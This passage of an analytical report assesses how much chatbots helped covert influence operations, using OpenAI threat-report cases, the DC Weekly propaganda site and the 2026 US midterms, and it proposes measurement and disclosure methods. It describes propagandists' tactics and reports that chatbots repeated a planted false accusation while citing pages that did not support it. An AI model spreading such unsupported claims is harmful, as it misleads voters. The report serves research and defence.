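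The best-documented success needed very little writing. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they emailed schools from an address purporting to belong to Lima's regional education directorate, telling them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to mention Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles associate with wartime massacres. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. Some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, the kind of amplification that Category 5 describes.

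Anyone who writes Spanish could draft such an email in a few minutes. The story spread because newspapers picked it up and it touched an old grievance. The Category 5 rating therefore does not measure what ChatGPT contributed. OpenAI could have made this clearer by rating the forged documents and recordings separately from everything else.

Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operatives tricked schools into holding events. If this is true, the operation could arguably be placed in Category 6, because real institutions acted on a forgery.

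AI probably made more difference to "Bogus Bylines". Its operators worked mostly in Persian and used ChatGPT to refine long English articles about the US-Iran conflict. They placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, or six or seven a month. One good editor could have handled that number, so the model gave the operators fluent English at low cost rather than greater volume. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

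One persona could publish without editorial review because it posted in the community section of the political site Daily Kos. OpenAI could test how much ChatGPT's edits improved an article's chances of publication, because its logs should contain articles from before and after the edits. It could show both versions to editors who agree to take part, without telling them which is which, and ask whether they would publish each one.

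The same people also had ChatGPT write batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The group therefore got very different results from articles and comments, despite using the same company's models for both. This fits the argument that distribution is the bottleneck, but readership of the articles is unknown. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but a follower count is weak evidence of how many people opened a particular article.

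The Burke Institute campaign used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a website, but OpenAI's models had not generated the website's articles. Another company's model may have helped write them, since some read like machine translation. One referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. A Telegram channel posing as an American outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". ChatGPT presumably helped the operators avoid more mistakes like these, which Brandt regards as one of AI's main benefits to the campaign. Typical posts still got few views, even though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

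OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the "Data Center Bandwagon" operators asked its model for short comments and comic strips blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills. The model also helped with routine tasks, such as writing code to automate logins on several platforms and extracting usernames for spreadsheets. These tasks may have saved the operators more labour than the comments, which are quick to write by hand. The model refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign meaningfully spread beyond its own activity.

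These posts probably had little influence on public opinion. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) cites a poll in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in August, up 12 percentage points since February and March. Electricity prices and local building plans are much more likely causes than a few fake accounts with little engagement. But a commentary published by AEI, a Washington think tank, used OpenAI's findings to call China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the debate. OpenAI had not claimed this, and Nimmo described the operation as jumping onto a genuine, existing argument.

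Across its cases, OpenAI has fairly consistently reported that its services did not significantly increase the audiences of influence operations. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) stated this in its subtitle, and Nimmo later told NPR that "better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes" (Engadget's *Foreign propagandists continue using ChatGPT in influence campaigns*). The logs support the modest claim that AI mostly made office work, translation and drafting easier in the operations OpenAI caught. They don't show how much money operators saved or how they used the time they saved.

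### What other investigators see

OpenAI has no direct access to a platform's records or to other companies' models. Other investigators have different blind spots:

| Investigator | Sees best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Drafts, plans and coding requests, including for work that never appears online | Views of the posts; work on other models |
| Meta | Links between accounts on its services, advertising purchases, and views of posts, even deleted ones | Most prompts; activity on other platforms |
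| Google | Requests to Gemini, and activity on YouTube | Posts on rival platforms; work on rival models |
| Graphika, NewsGuard and other outsiders | Public activity across many platforms over several years, whatever model produced it | Private planning; who saw the posts; often, who runs the accounts |

A second investigator can uncover more of an operation, as in the Burke Institute case. Using information from OpenAI, Meta found that the operators had tried to place fabricated research papers, with fictitious authors, on genuine academic hosting sites. A developer that looked only for social media posts could easily miss these attempts.

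The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" uploaded or edited reports on building trustworthy Facebook personas, keeping backup accounts and buying advertisements to extend their reach. OpenAI could read these plans, but Meta is in a much better position to establish whether the accounts existed, whether anyone bought the advertisements and how many people saw them.

Anthropic's 2026 threat report has the same strengths and gaps as OpenAI's. Each company can fill some of the other's gaps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked the people behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before, to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. Without Anthropic's findings, OpenAI might have assumed that its ban had ended the campaign. Google could in principle trace a video from a Gemini prompt to its audience on YouTube, but could not keep tracking it after someone reposted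 it on TikTok.

Outside investigators can follow a campaign whether or not its operators use AI. Graphika named the Chinese network Spamouflage in 2019, three years before ChatGPT existed. In 2022 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant traced fake accounts that attacked a rare-earths company's plans for a plant in Texas. OpenAI used that earlier work to interpret "Tech and Tariffs", in which related accounts falsely claimed that somebody had compromised their ChatGPT data. The history gives investigators a baseline because it shows that China-linked operators were already attacking foreign companies in strategic industries without using chatbots.

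Outsiders can also count the results of campaigns that no developer has reported. NewsGuard did this for Storm-1516's French stories, but it couldn't read the prompts behind them. Prompts can also change who a campaign is attributed to. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the "Dark Clark" logs provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

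### Who gets caught, and who reports it

Published cases are an unrepresentative sample of AI-assisted influence operations. OpenAI's reports include an operator only if it used OpenAI's models, was caught, and interested the company enough to write up the case. The reports may therefore miss the most capable operators, who are careful, as well as the least capable, whose work is too uninteresting to publish.

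Open-weight models leave the largest gap in providers' logs. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement had tried to plan "cyber special operations" with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, China's strategy for such operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally. If so, the Chinese operations visible to OpenAI could be atypical. OpenAI doesn't know why the operators in its June cases used an American model to criticise American AI.

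Chat logs can also make an operation look smaller or simpler than it is, because they record only the work that operators bring to the chatbot. OpenAI learned about the schools, the front and the recruited staff in "Dark Clark" largely because the operators had ChatGPT write their reports. If they had written those reports in a word processor, the logs might have contained only a few forged documents, and the operation would have looked much smaller.

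Such reports are valuable but unreliable evidence of success. The "Dark Clark" operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warns against accepting their claims at face value. People who have to impress a superior or win a client have good reason to exaggerate. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT to write performance reviews of their work, and another operation that used it to make marketing materials. Investigators should count a claimed success only if they find separate evidence both that the event happened and that the operators caused it, since a matching newspaper story may confirm only that the event happened.

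The companies have their own interests. OpenAI, for example, benefits from looking vigilant and from evidence that its products do little for propagandists. It had a further interest in the June report because the campaign opposed the construction of data centres, which OpenAI needs. CyberScoop notes that the company "is not a neutral party" but adds that OpenAI did not claim foreign propaganda was driving opposition. That restraint makes the finding more credible. Still, OpenAI writes in the report that it advances its mission by building "democratic AI", and readers can't tell whether the company would have reported a similar campaign in favour of data centres.

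### What companies could disclose

More case studies of the same kind would not fix the selection problem, which arises because companies choose which operations to publish. Companies could start by stating, for each period, how many suspected operations they investigated, confirmed and left out of their reports, and how many investigators they had. Without these figures, a rise from 12 published operations a year to 24 could mean that misuse doubled or that the company hired more people. Reporting on a fixed schedule would also make it harder for companies to choose cases and dates that suit them. Brandt wants AI companies to make threat reporting routine, as social media companies have.

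A detection rate would be even more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside investigators expose 20 operations, and OpenAI's records later show that all 20 used ChatGPT. If OpenAI had already found six of them on its own, its detection rate on this list would be 30%. The 30 operations it has exposed would then suggest a total of about 100 (30 / 0.3).

This estimate works only if the two groups of investigators find operations independently. If OpenAI's tips led outsiders to some cases, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. With 12 shared cases instead of six, the estimated total falls to 50. Operations that are hard for everyone to find also make the estimate too low, so the true number could be well above either figure. Companies could also have a separate team run mock operations and count how many the investigators catch, as long as the team is as careful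 as real operators. Neither method would show how many operations use only open-weight models.

Companies should also publish or share indicators, which are details such as domains, account names and distinctive text that help others recognise a campaign. In the "Stop News" case, OpenAI listed four web domains publicly and gave indicators to authorities and platforms. Public lists let independent researchers check the company's conclusions, but they also warn the operators and can expose innocent people, such as the recruits in Latin America. Companies could avoid much of that harm by sharing indicators privately first and publishing a reduced list later.

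The most useful exchange for measuring the effect of the model itself would have OpenAI send a platform the posts it has matched to ChatGPT, and the platform return view counts for those posts and for the campaign's other posts. If the AI-written posts made up 4% of the campaign's posts and received 4% of its views, they averaged no more views than the rest. OpenAI would still need to know how much cheaper they were to produce, and whether the operators would have posted them at all without the model.

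## Estimating the effect on a population and judging the risk

Even if platforms told developers exactly how many people saw each AI-written post, developers still wouldn't know how many of those people changed their minds or votes. To estimate that for a whole population, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the posts. They can't observe what would have happened, so they look for a place, period or group of people that can approximate it.

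### Finding a comparison

Suppose 60% of people in one region trust election officials before a campaign and 52% do afterwards. A plain before-and-after comparison blames the campaign for all eight points. But if trust also fell from 61% to 56% in a similar region that the campaign ignored, other causes probably account for five of them:

effect = (60 − 52) − (61 − 56) = 3 percentage points

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that trust would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the campaign. Researchers can check whether trust changed by similar amounts in both regions in earlier years. If it did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven. The estimate is too high if the campaign's organizers chose the target region because trust was already falling there, and too low if the campaign's posts also reached the comparison region.

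In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control changes who sees the content. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 publications and found only two more that suggested how to measure effects on a whole society, for example by studying what happened after sudden policy changes. Malaysia and Indonesia created a possible natural experiment when they blocked Grok in January 2026. Researchers could compare reports of sexual deepfakes there with reports in neighbouring countries that left Grok available. They would have to assume that nothing else set the two countries apart that month. This is doubtful, because the outcry that led to the blocks may also have encouraged more victims to come forward.

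In a panel survey, researchers question the same people several times, so lasting differences between those people bias the estimate less. The researchers need a good record of what each person saw, preferably from donated data, since people remember their feeds poorly. They also have to assume that people who saw the content would otherwise have changed in the same way as those who didn't. This assumption often fails. For example, someone who is drifting towards a party may start following accounts that share its propaganda, and the propaganda will then seem to have caused the drift.

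Random assignment lets researchers separate the effect of content from the effect of outside events. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written warnings protect people against false claims about elections. They surveyed 5,432 registered US voters in the last days before the 2024 election and 4,385 the week after it. The election result probably changed many people's trust between the two rounds, but it affected every randomly assigned group, so the researchers could still compare the groups. In a panel without random assignment, they might have mistaken the effect of the result for the effect of the content.

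### A propaganda site that adopted AI

The best before-and-after evidence on AI in a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-run website with invented journalists that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from hyperpartisan sites and changed little except the name of the source. From 20 September, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. They also used AI to score each article's importance. Outsiders know this because the operators accidentally published parts of the model's instructions and replies.

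In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline to avoid overstating the increase.

Wack and colleagues had no control site, however. The war between Israel and Hamas began 17 days after the switch to AI, and other news sites probably published more too. If similar sites without AI had raised their output by half, AI would account for a 1.6-fold increase (2.4 / 1.5). They acknowledge that other changes inside the operation could also have contributed.

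The researchers' evidence that the site covered a broader range of topics is mixed. A measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55%, which they describe as almost double. The measure captures how many topics the average article mixes, so it could rise without the site covering anything new. A separate classifier found much more content about guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. The operators changed their sources at the same time, which may explain part of this increase. But AI made the new sources usable, because it could translate Russian articles and add a cynical slant to mainstream ones.

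To measure persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site about equally credible with either set. The sample was too small to rule out a modest loss of persuasiveness. Still, the older articles were copies of human writing, so the operators seem to have increased their output without losing much quality.

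This doesn't mean that DC Weekly had 2.4 times the effect. The study didn't measure how many people read the site, and most of its articles were filler that made it look like a real newspaper. The operators hid about a dozen invented stories among them. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one of these stories, which said that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. More filler may not have led any more people to believe it.

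Two of the same researchers, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, have since measured how far such stories spread, as they describe in an interview, Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026). They followed 11 false stories about Zelenskyy from Storm-1516 and counted posts on X that contained both his name and a word specific to the story, such as "yacht" or "Cartier". Before each story appeared, almost nobody used the two words together. In the week after, about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy were about the story, on average.

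The near-zero baseline makes this comparison convincing even without a control group. But the 8% may include posts that mock or debunk the stories, as well as posts by influencers working for the campaign. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which probably spread further than most. And because the 8% is the effect of the whole campaign, we can't tell from it how much AI contributed. Linvill argues that such campaigns aim to change what people talk about more than what they believe. If so, a study that measures only beliefs could miss their main effect.

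### AI in the 2024 and 2026 elections

Most of the evidence for 2024 consists of individual cases. A report from the Social Science Research Council describes three US presidential campaigns that offered voters a chatbot version of the candidate, and a candidate for Pennsylvania's legislature who used a fully synthetic robocaller. None of these candidates won, but most were long shots. CyberScoop reported Meta's statement that the fake news outlets of Doppelganger, a large Russian operation that experimented with AI, got little amplification from real users on Meta's platforms.

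AI users weren't always trying to deceive. In an interview study of Taiwan and India, also called *Generative Propaganda*, Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. All this evidence is consistent with a small effect on the 2024 elections, but none of it measures votes.

Reaching a large audience isn't evidence that AI influenced it. Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its 2016 campaign, and it reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Researchers still disagree about whether that campaign had any concrete impact.

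AI was much more visible in the 2026 US midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September, backed by just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By October the total had reached 220 ads and $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

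The researchers found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, so they certainly missed some. The $137 million is the estimated spending on ads that contain AI material. Much of that money would presumably have gone to conventional ads if AI hadn't existed, so the figure measures adoption of AI, not additional persuasion.

After the vote, NPR published Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), but election results can't show whether the ads swayed voters. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas, but he might have won by more without the deepfakes. Pro-Republican sponsors were behind 80% of the AI ads that Wesleyan had found by September, and Republicans then lost badly. That doesn't show that the ads backfired, since parties tend to spend most where they fear losing.

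A natural experiment could give a better estimate. Voters in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a television market's boundary are often similar but see different ads. Researchers could estimate the ads' effect by comparing how votes changed on each side between elections, assuming that campaigns didn't also canvass the two sides differently. To isolate AI's contribution, they would have to compare AI ads with conventional ads carrying similar messages.

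Researchers at Utah Valley University showed 632 people real or deepfake videos about a fictional ballot initiative, and the deepfakes swayed opinion about as well as the real videos did (KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*). If that holds for real campaigns, AI mainly makes persuasion cheaper or lets a campaign show things that never happened. Nobody had an existing opinion of the fictional initiative, though, so the videos probably moved people more than they would have in a Senate race.

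### Effects that no single message shows

Fakes can do damage even when nobody believes them, because people may start to doubt genuine recordings. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worried about this before the midterms. Measuring this effect requires tests that include real clips. Suppose people accept 80% of real clips and 40% of fakes one year, then 60% of real clips and 20% of fakes the next. A test that used only fakes would show an improvement, even though people have become no better at telling real clips from fakes and now reject twice as many real ones.

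Remedies can have the same side effect. Viewers became more sceptical of political ads that carried an AI disclaimer, even when the ads contained no AI content, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The study came from a foundation run by political consultants, who have an interest in fewer disclaimers, so it would be worth repeating independently.

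A campaign can also mislead people about what others think. Fake likes and shares make a position look more popular than it is, as Renée DiResta explains in *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained* (McCourt School of Public Policy). In one case, Chinese operatives had ChatGPT write comments attacking a Taiwanese game, and then a long article claiming the game had received "widespread backlash" (*For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived*, The Diplomat, 2025). Repetition also makes claims seem truer. Older campaigns exploited this by posting the same text from many accounts, while AI can paraphrase the text for each account. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines this method.

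To detect a false impression of consensus, researchers should ask people both what they think and what they believe others think. Suppose 30% of voters in a region distrust the vote count, and the average voter's estimate of that share rises from 32% to 41% during a campaign. The campaign may not have changed anyone's own view, but candidates who share the mistaken estimate might start to campaign against the election officials. Researchers would need a comparison region too, since ordinary news coverage could have the same effect.

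Chatbots can spread planted stories to people who never saw the original post. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. Researchers linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516. The video got more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim, and AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. For the first few hours after a story appears, there may be no reliable reporting to contradict it, a gap researchers call a data void.

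How many people this affects depends on what counts as using AI. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But in a survey that Xinhua describes, about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary. The summaries appear whether or not anyone asks for them, so many people who saw one would truthfully say they hadn't used a chatbot.

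An audit that Bode and Groome describe found that AI tools were accurate 92% to 95% of the time on when, where and how to vote, and less accurate in Spanish. At those rates, if 20 million people had each asked one such question, between 1 million and 1.6 million would have received a wrong answer. Fewer would have been misled, because some of the errors would have been harmless and some people would have checked elsewhere. To find out how many voters were misled, researchers could survey people who had planned to vote about where they got their information, and check whether it sent them to the right place. Lai and colleagues suggest a study of this kind.

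### Combining the numbers

Few studies cover the whole path from a post to a vote, so evaluators usually have to combine several. Suppose a covert campaign reaches 2 million accounts before an election:

| Step | Rate | People left | Best source for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts reached | – | 2,000,000 | Platform exposure logs |
| Belong to voters | 40% | 800,000 | Platform data on age and location, checked with a survey |
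| Read the post | 10% | 80,000 | Viewing-time logs, or volunteers' browser extensions |
| Change their intended vote | 1% | 800 | A randomised trial in a realistic feed |
| Stay changed until election day | 50% | 400 | A follow-up survey of the trial's participants |

The campaign changes 400 votes. If all 400 people switch from one leading candidate to the other, the gap changes by 800 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

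The model's marginal effect excludes votes that the same actor would have changed without it. If the actor would have changed 250 of the 400 votes anyway, for example by reaching 1.25 million accounts instead of 2 million, the marginal effect is 150 votes. Tests with matched teams, combined with platform data on reach, can help estimate how many votes the actor would have changed without the model. The calculation also assumes that readers respond equally to posts written with and without AI, which the survey of DC Weekly's readers makes plausible.

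All four rates in the table are uncertain. Suppose each could be three times too high or too low. If all four errors went in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of 81 (3⁴). Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined factor is only about 3^√4, or nine, which gives a range of roughly 44 to 3,600 votes.

Using the same factor for every rate is a simplification, since 40% and 50% can't triple. A more realistic evaluator might know the share of voters to within a factor of 1.25, the share who read the post to within 3, the share who change their vote to within 5, and the share who stay changed to within 1.5. Persuasion gets the widest range because most trials pay people to read and measure opinions on issues instead of votes. The combined factor is then 7.4. Here is how much each study would narrow it:

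| New study | What it achieves | Combined factor afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of account holders | Exact share of voters | 7.3 |
| Follow-up survey | Exact share who stay changed | 7.1 |
| Viewing-time logs | Share who read, to within 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Randomised trial | Share who change, to within 2 | 4.0 |
| Logs and trial together | Both of the above | 2.3 |

The trial narrows the range most, but it's expensive. Measuring a one-point change in votes to within half a point either way takes about 77,000 people per group, or about 15,000 if researchers ask about voting intentions beforehand and the answers account for four fifths of the variation. The platform may already have the viewing logs, so the evaluator should ask for those first. A follow-up survey would barely help, because the evaluator already has a fair idea of how quickly such effects fade.

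### When the range straddles the threshold

Suppose the developer decided before release to restrict the model if the marginal effect of such a campaign exceeded 500 votes. Dividing and multiplying the central estimate of 150 votes by the uncertainty factor of 7.4 gives a range of about 20 to 1,100. This range includes the threshold, so the developer can't say whether the effect is above or below it.

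If the factor marks a 95% range and the errors are roughly symmetrical on a log scale, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the effect exceeds 500. Restricting the model then makes sense if exceeding the threshold would do more than about eight times the damage of the restriction. People will disagree about how to compare a distorted election with a month's delay for millions of users, but they can at least use the calculation to see where they disagree.

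The developer should also ask whether more evidence could arrive in time to change the decision. If the viewing logs and the trial both confirmed the central estimates, the range would shrink to about 64 to 350 votes, which is below the threshold. The trial alone would leave a range of 38 to 600. If the election is three weeks away and the trial takes three months, the developer has to act on the wide range. It can then choose a measure that is easy to undo, such as tighter limits on political content until the polls close.

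This estimate also takes the 2 million accounts as given. A platform can count them after a campaign, but before release the developer has to estimate how many such campaigns there will be and how often one spreads this far. That could easily add another factor of ten to the uncertainty.

### Monitoring after release

A pre-release estimate goes out of date when the model, its users or its competitors change. Developers therefore need to decide what to track and what result would reopen the assessment. The triggers below are illustrations, and each company would have to set its own from its normal levels:

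| What to track | Who can report it | Trigger for a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed operations and scams per investigator | Developer | Twice the level of the previous six months |
| Views of posts matched to the model | Platform | One campaign passes a million views in a week |
| Planted stories in chatbot answers | Independent testers | The model repeats a new story in over 5% of tests |
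| Wrong voting information | Election officials | The same error appears in two places |
| Scammers' cost per victim | Police, banks and platforms | A fall of one half |
| Trust in real footage, and beliefs about others' opinions | Survey researchers | A five-point change not seen in comparison countries |
| New tools, longer memory or an equally capable open model | Developer | Any of these |

The marginal risk of a developer's model can fall when an equally good open model is available, so a new assessment should be able to loosen restrictions as well as tighten them.

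Monitoring has to match the speed of the harm. Most of the Talarico video's known audience saw it within a day, so a quarterly threat report would have come too late. Trust in real footage changes slowly enough for a yearly survey. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A company that checks 20 measures every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about one a week. An alarm should therefore trigger a quick check, and a full assessment only if that check confirms it.

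Independent testers can provide some of the fastest evidence. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Repeating the same questions in each round shows whether a model has changed. Testers also need to add new false stories within hours of their appearance, while there is still little reliable information about them online.

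Reports are useful only if they reach someone who can act. Threat reports from companies and independent monitors give the public "a glimpse" of foreign tactics, according to the summary of Tisler's *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (2026). *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between the US federal government and its state and industry partners before the midterms. Bode and Groome also describe a sizeable gap in communication between AI companies and election officials. A county clerk who notices a chatbot giving the wrong polling date may have nobody to call. Developers could fix that cheaply by staffing a contact point and setting a deadline for replies during elections.

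### Acting before anyone has measured the harm

Some effects may matter even if they are too small to measure. A shift of 0.1 percentage points can decide a close election, but a simple trial would need about 3.9 million people per group to detect it reliably, and nobody can rerun the election to check whether the shift changed the result. A government that waited for proof of such an effect would never act, and waiting for proof would give companies a reason to withhold the relevant data they hold.

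Those who want early action can also point to how easy the abuse has become. Before the midterms, the Stanford researcher Robb Willer warned that AI agents could flood social media with divisive campaigns, and that this "would not be technically difficult" (Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*). Wack and colleagues call for immediate action based on what happened at DC Weekly. Their results show that propagandists gain from AI, which is a good reason to investigate and ban them, but not that readers were any worse off than before.

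The case against acting early is that unmeasured risks can justify almost any restriction, since people can always imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Lai and colleagues warn that policies made without measurement may miss the real problems or leave people worse off. The AI disclaimers could be an example if they make voters distrust honest ads. Constant warnings about deepfakes could also lead people to dismiss real evidence of wrongdoing. Limits on political content restrict legitimate campaigners, who obey them, more than covert operators, who can switch to an open model.

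Each side's argument fits some measures better than others. Users lose very little when a chatbot tells them that no reliable source has confirmed a day-old accusation, so developers shouldn't wait for proof that such answers change votes. Withholding a model from everyone, or banning AI from political advertising, is a much greater loss and should require evidence of a marginal effect. Between these extremes, a regulator could impose temporary precautions that expire on a fixed date unless new evidence supports them, and lift them sooner for companies that give researchers the data to test whether the precautions are needed.
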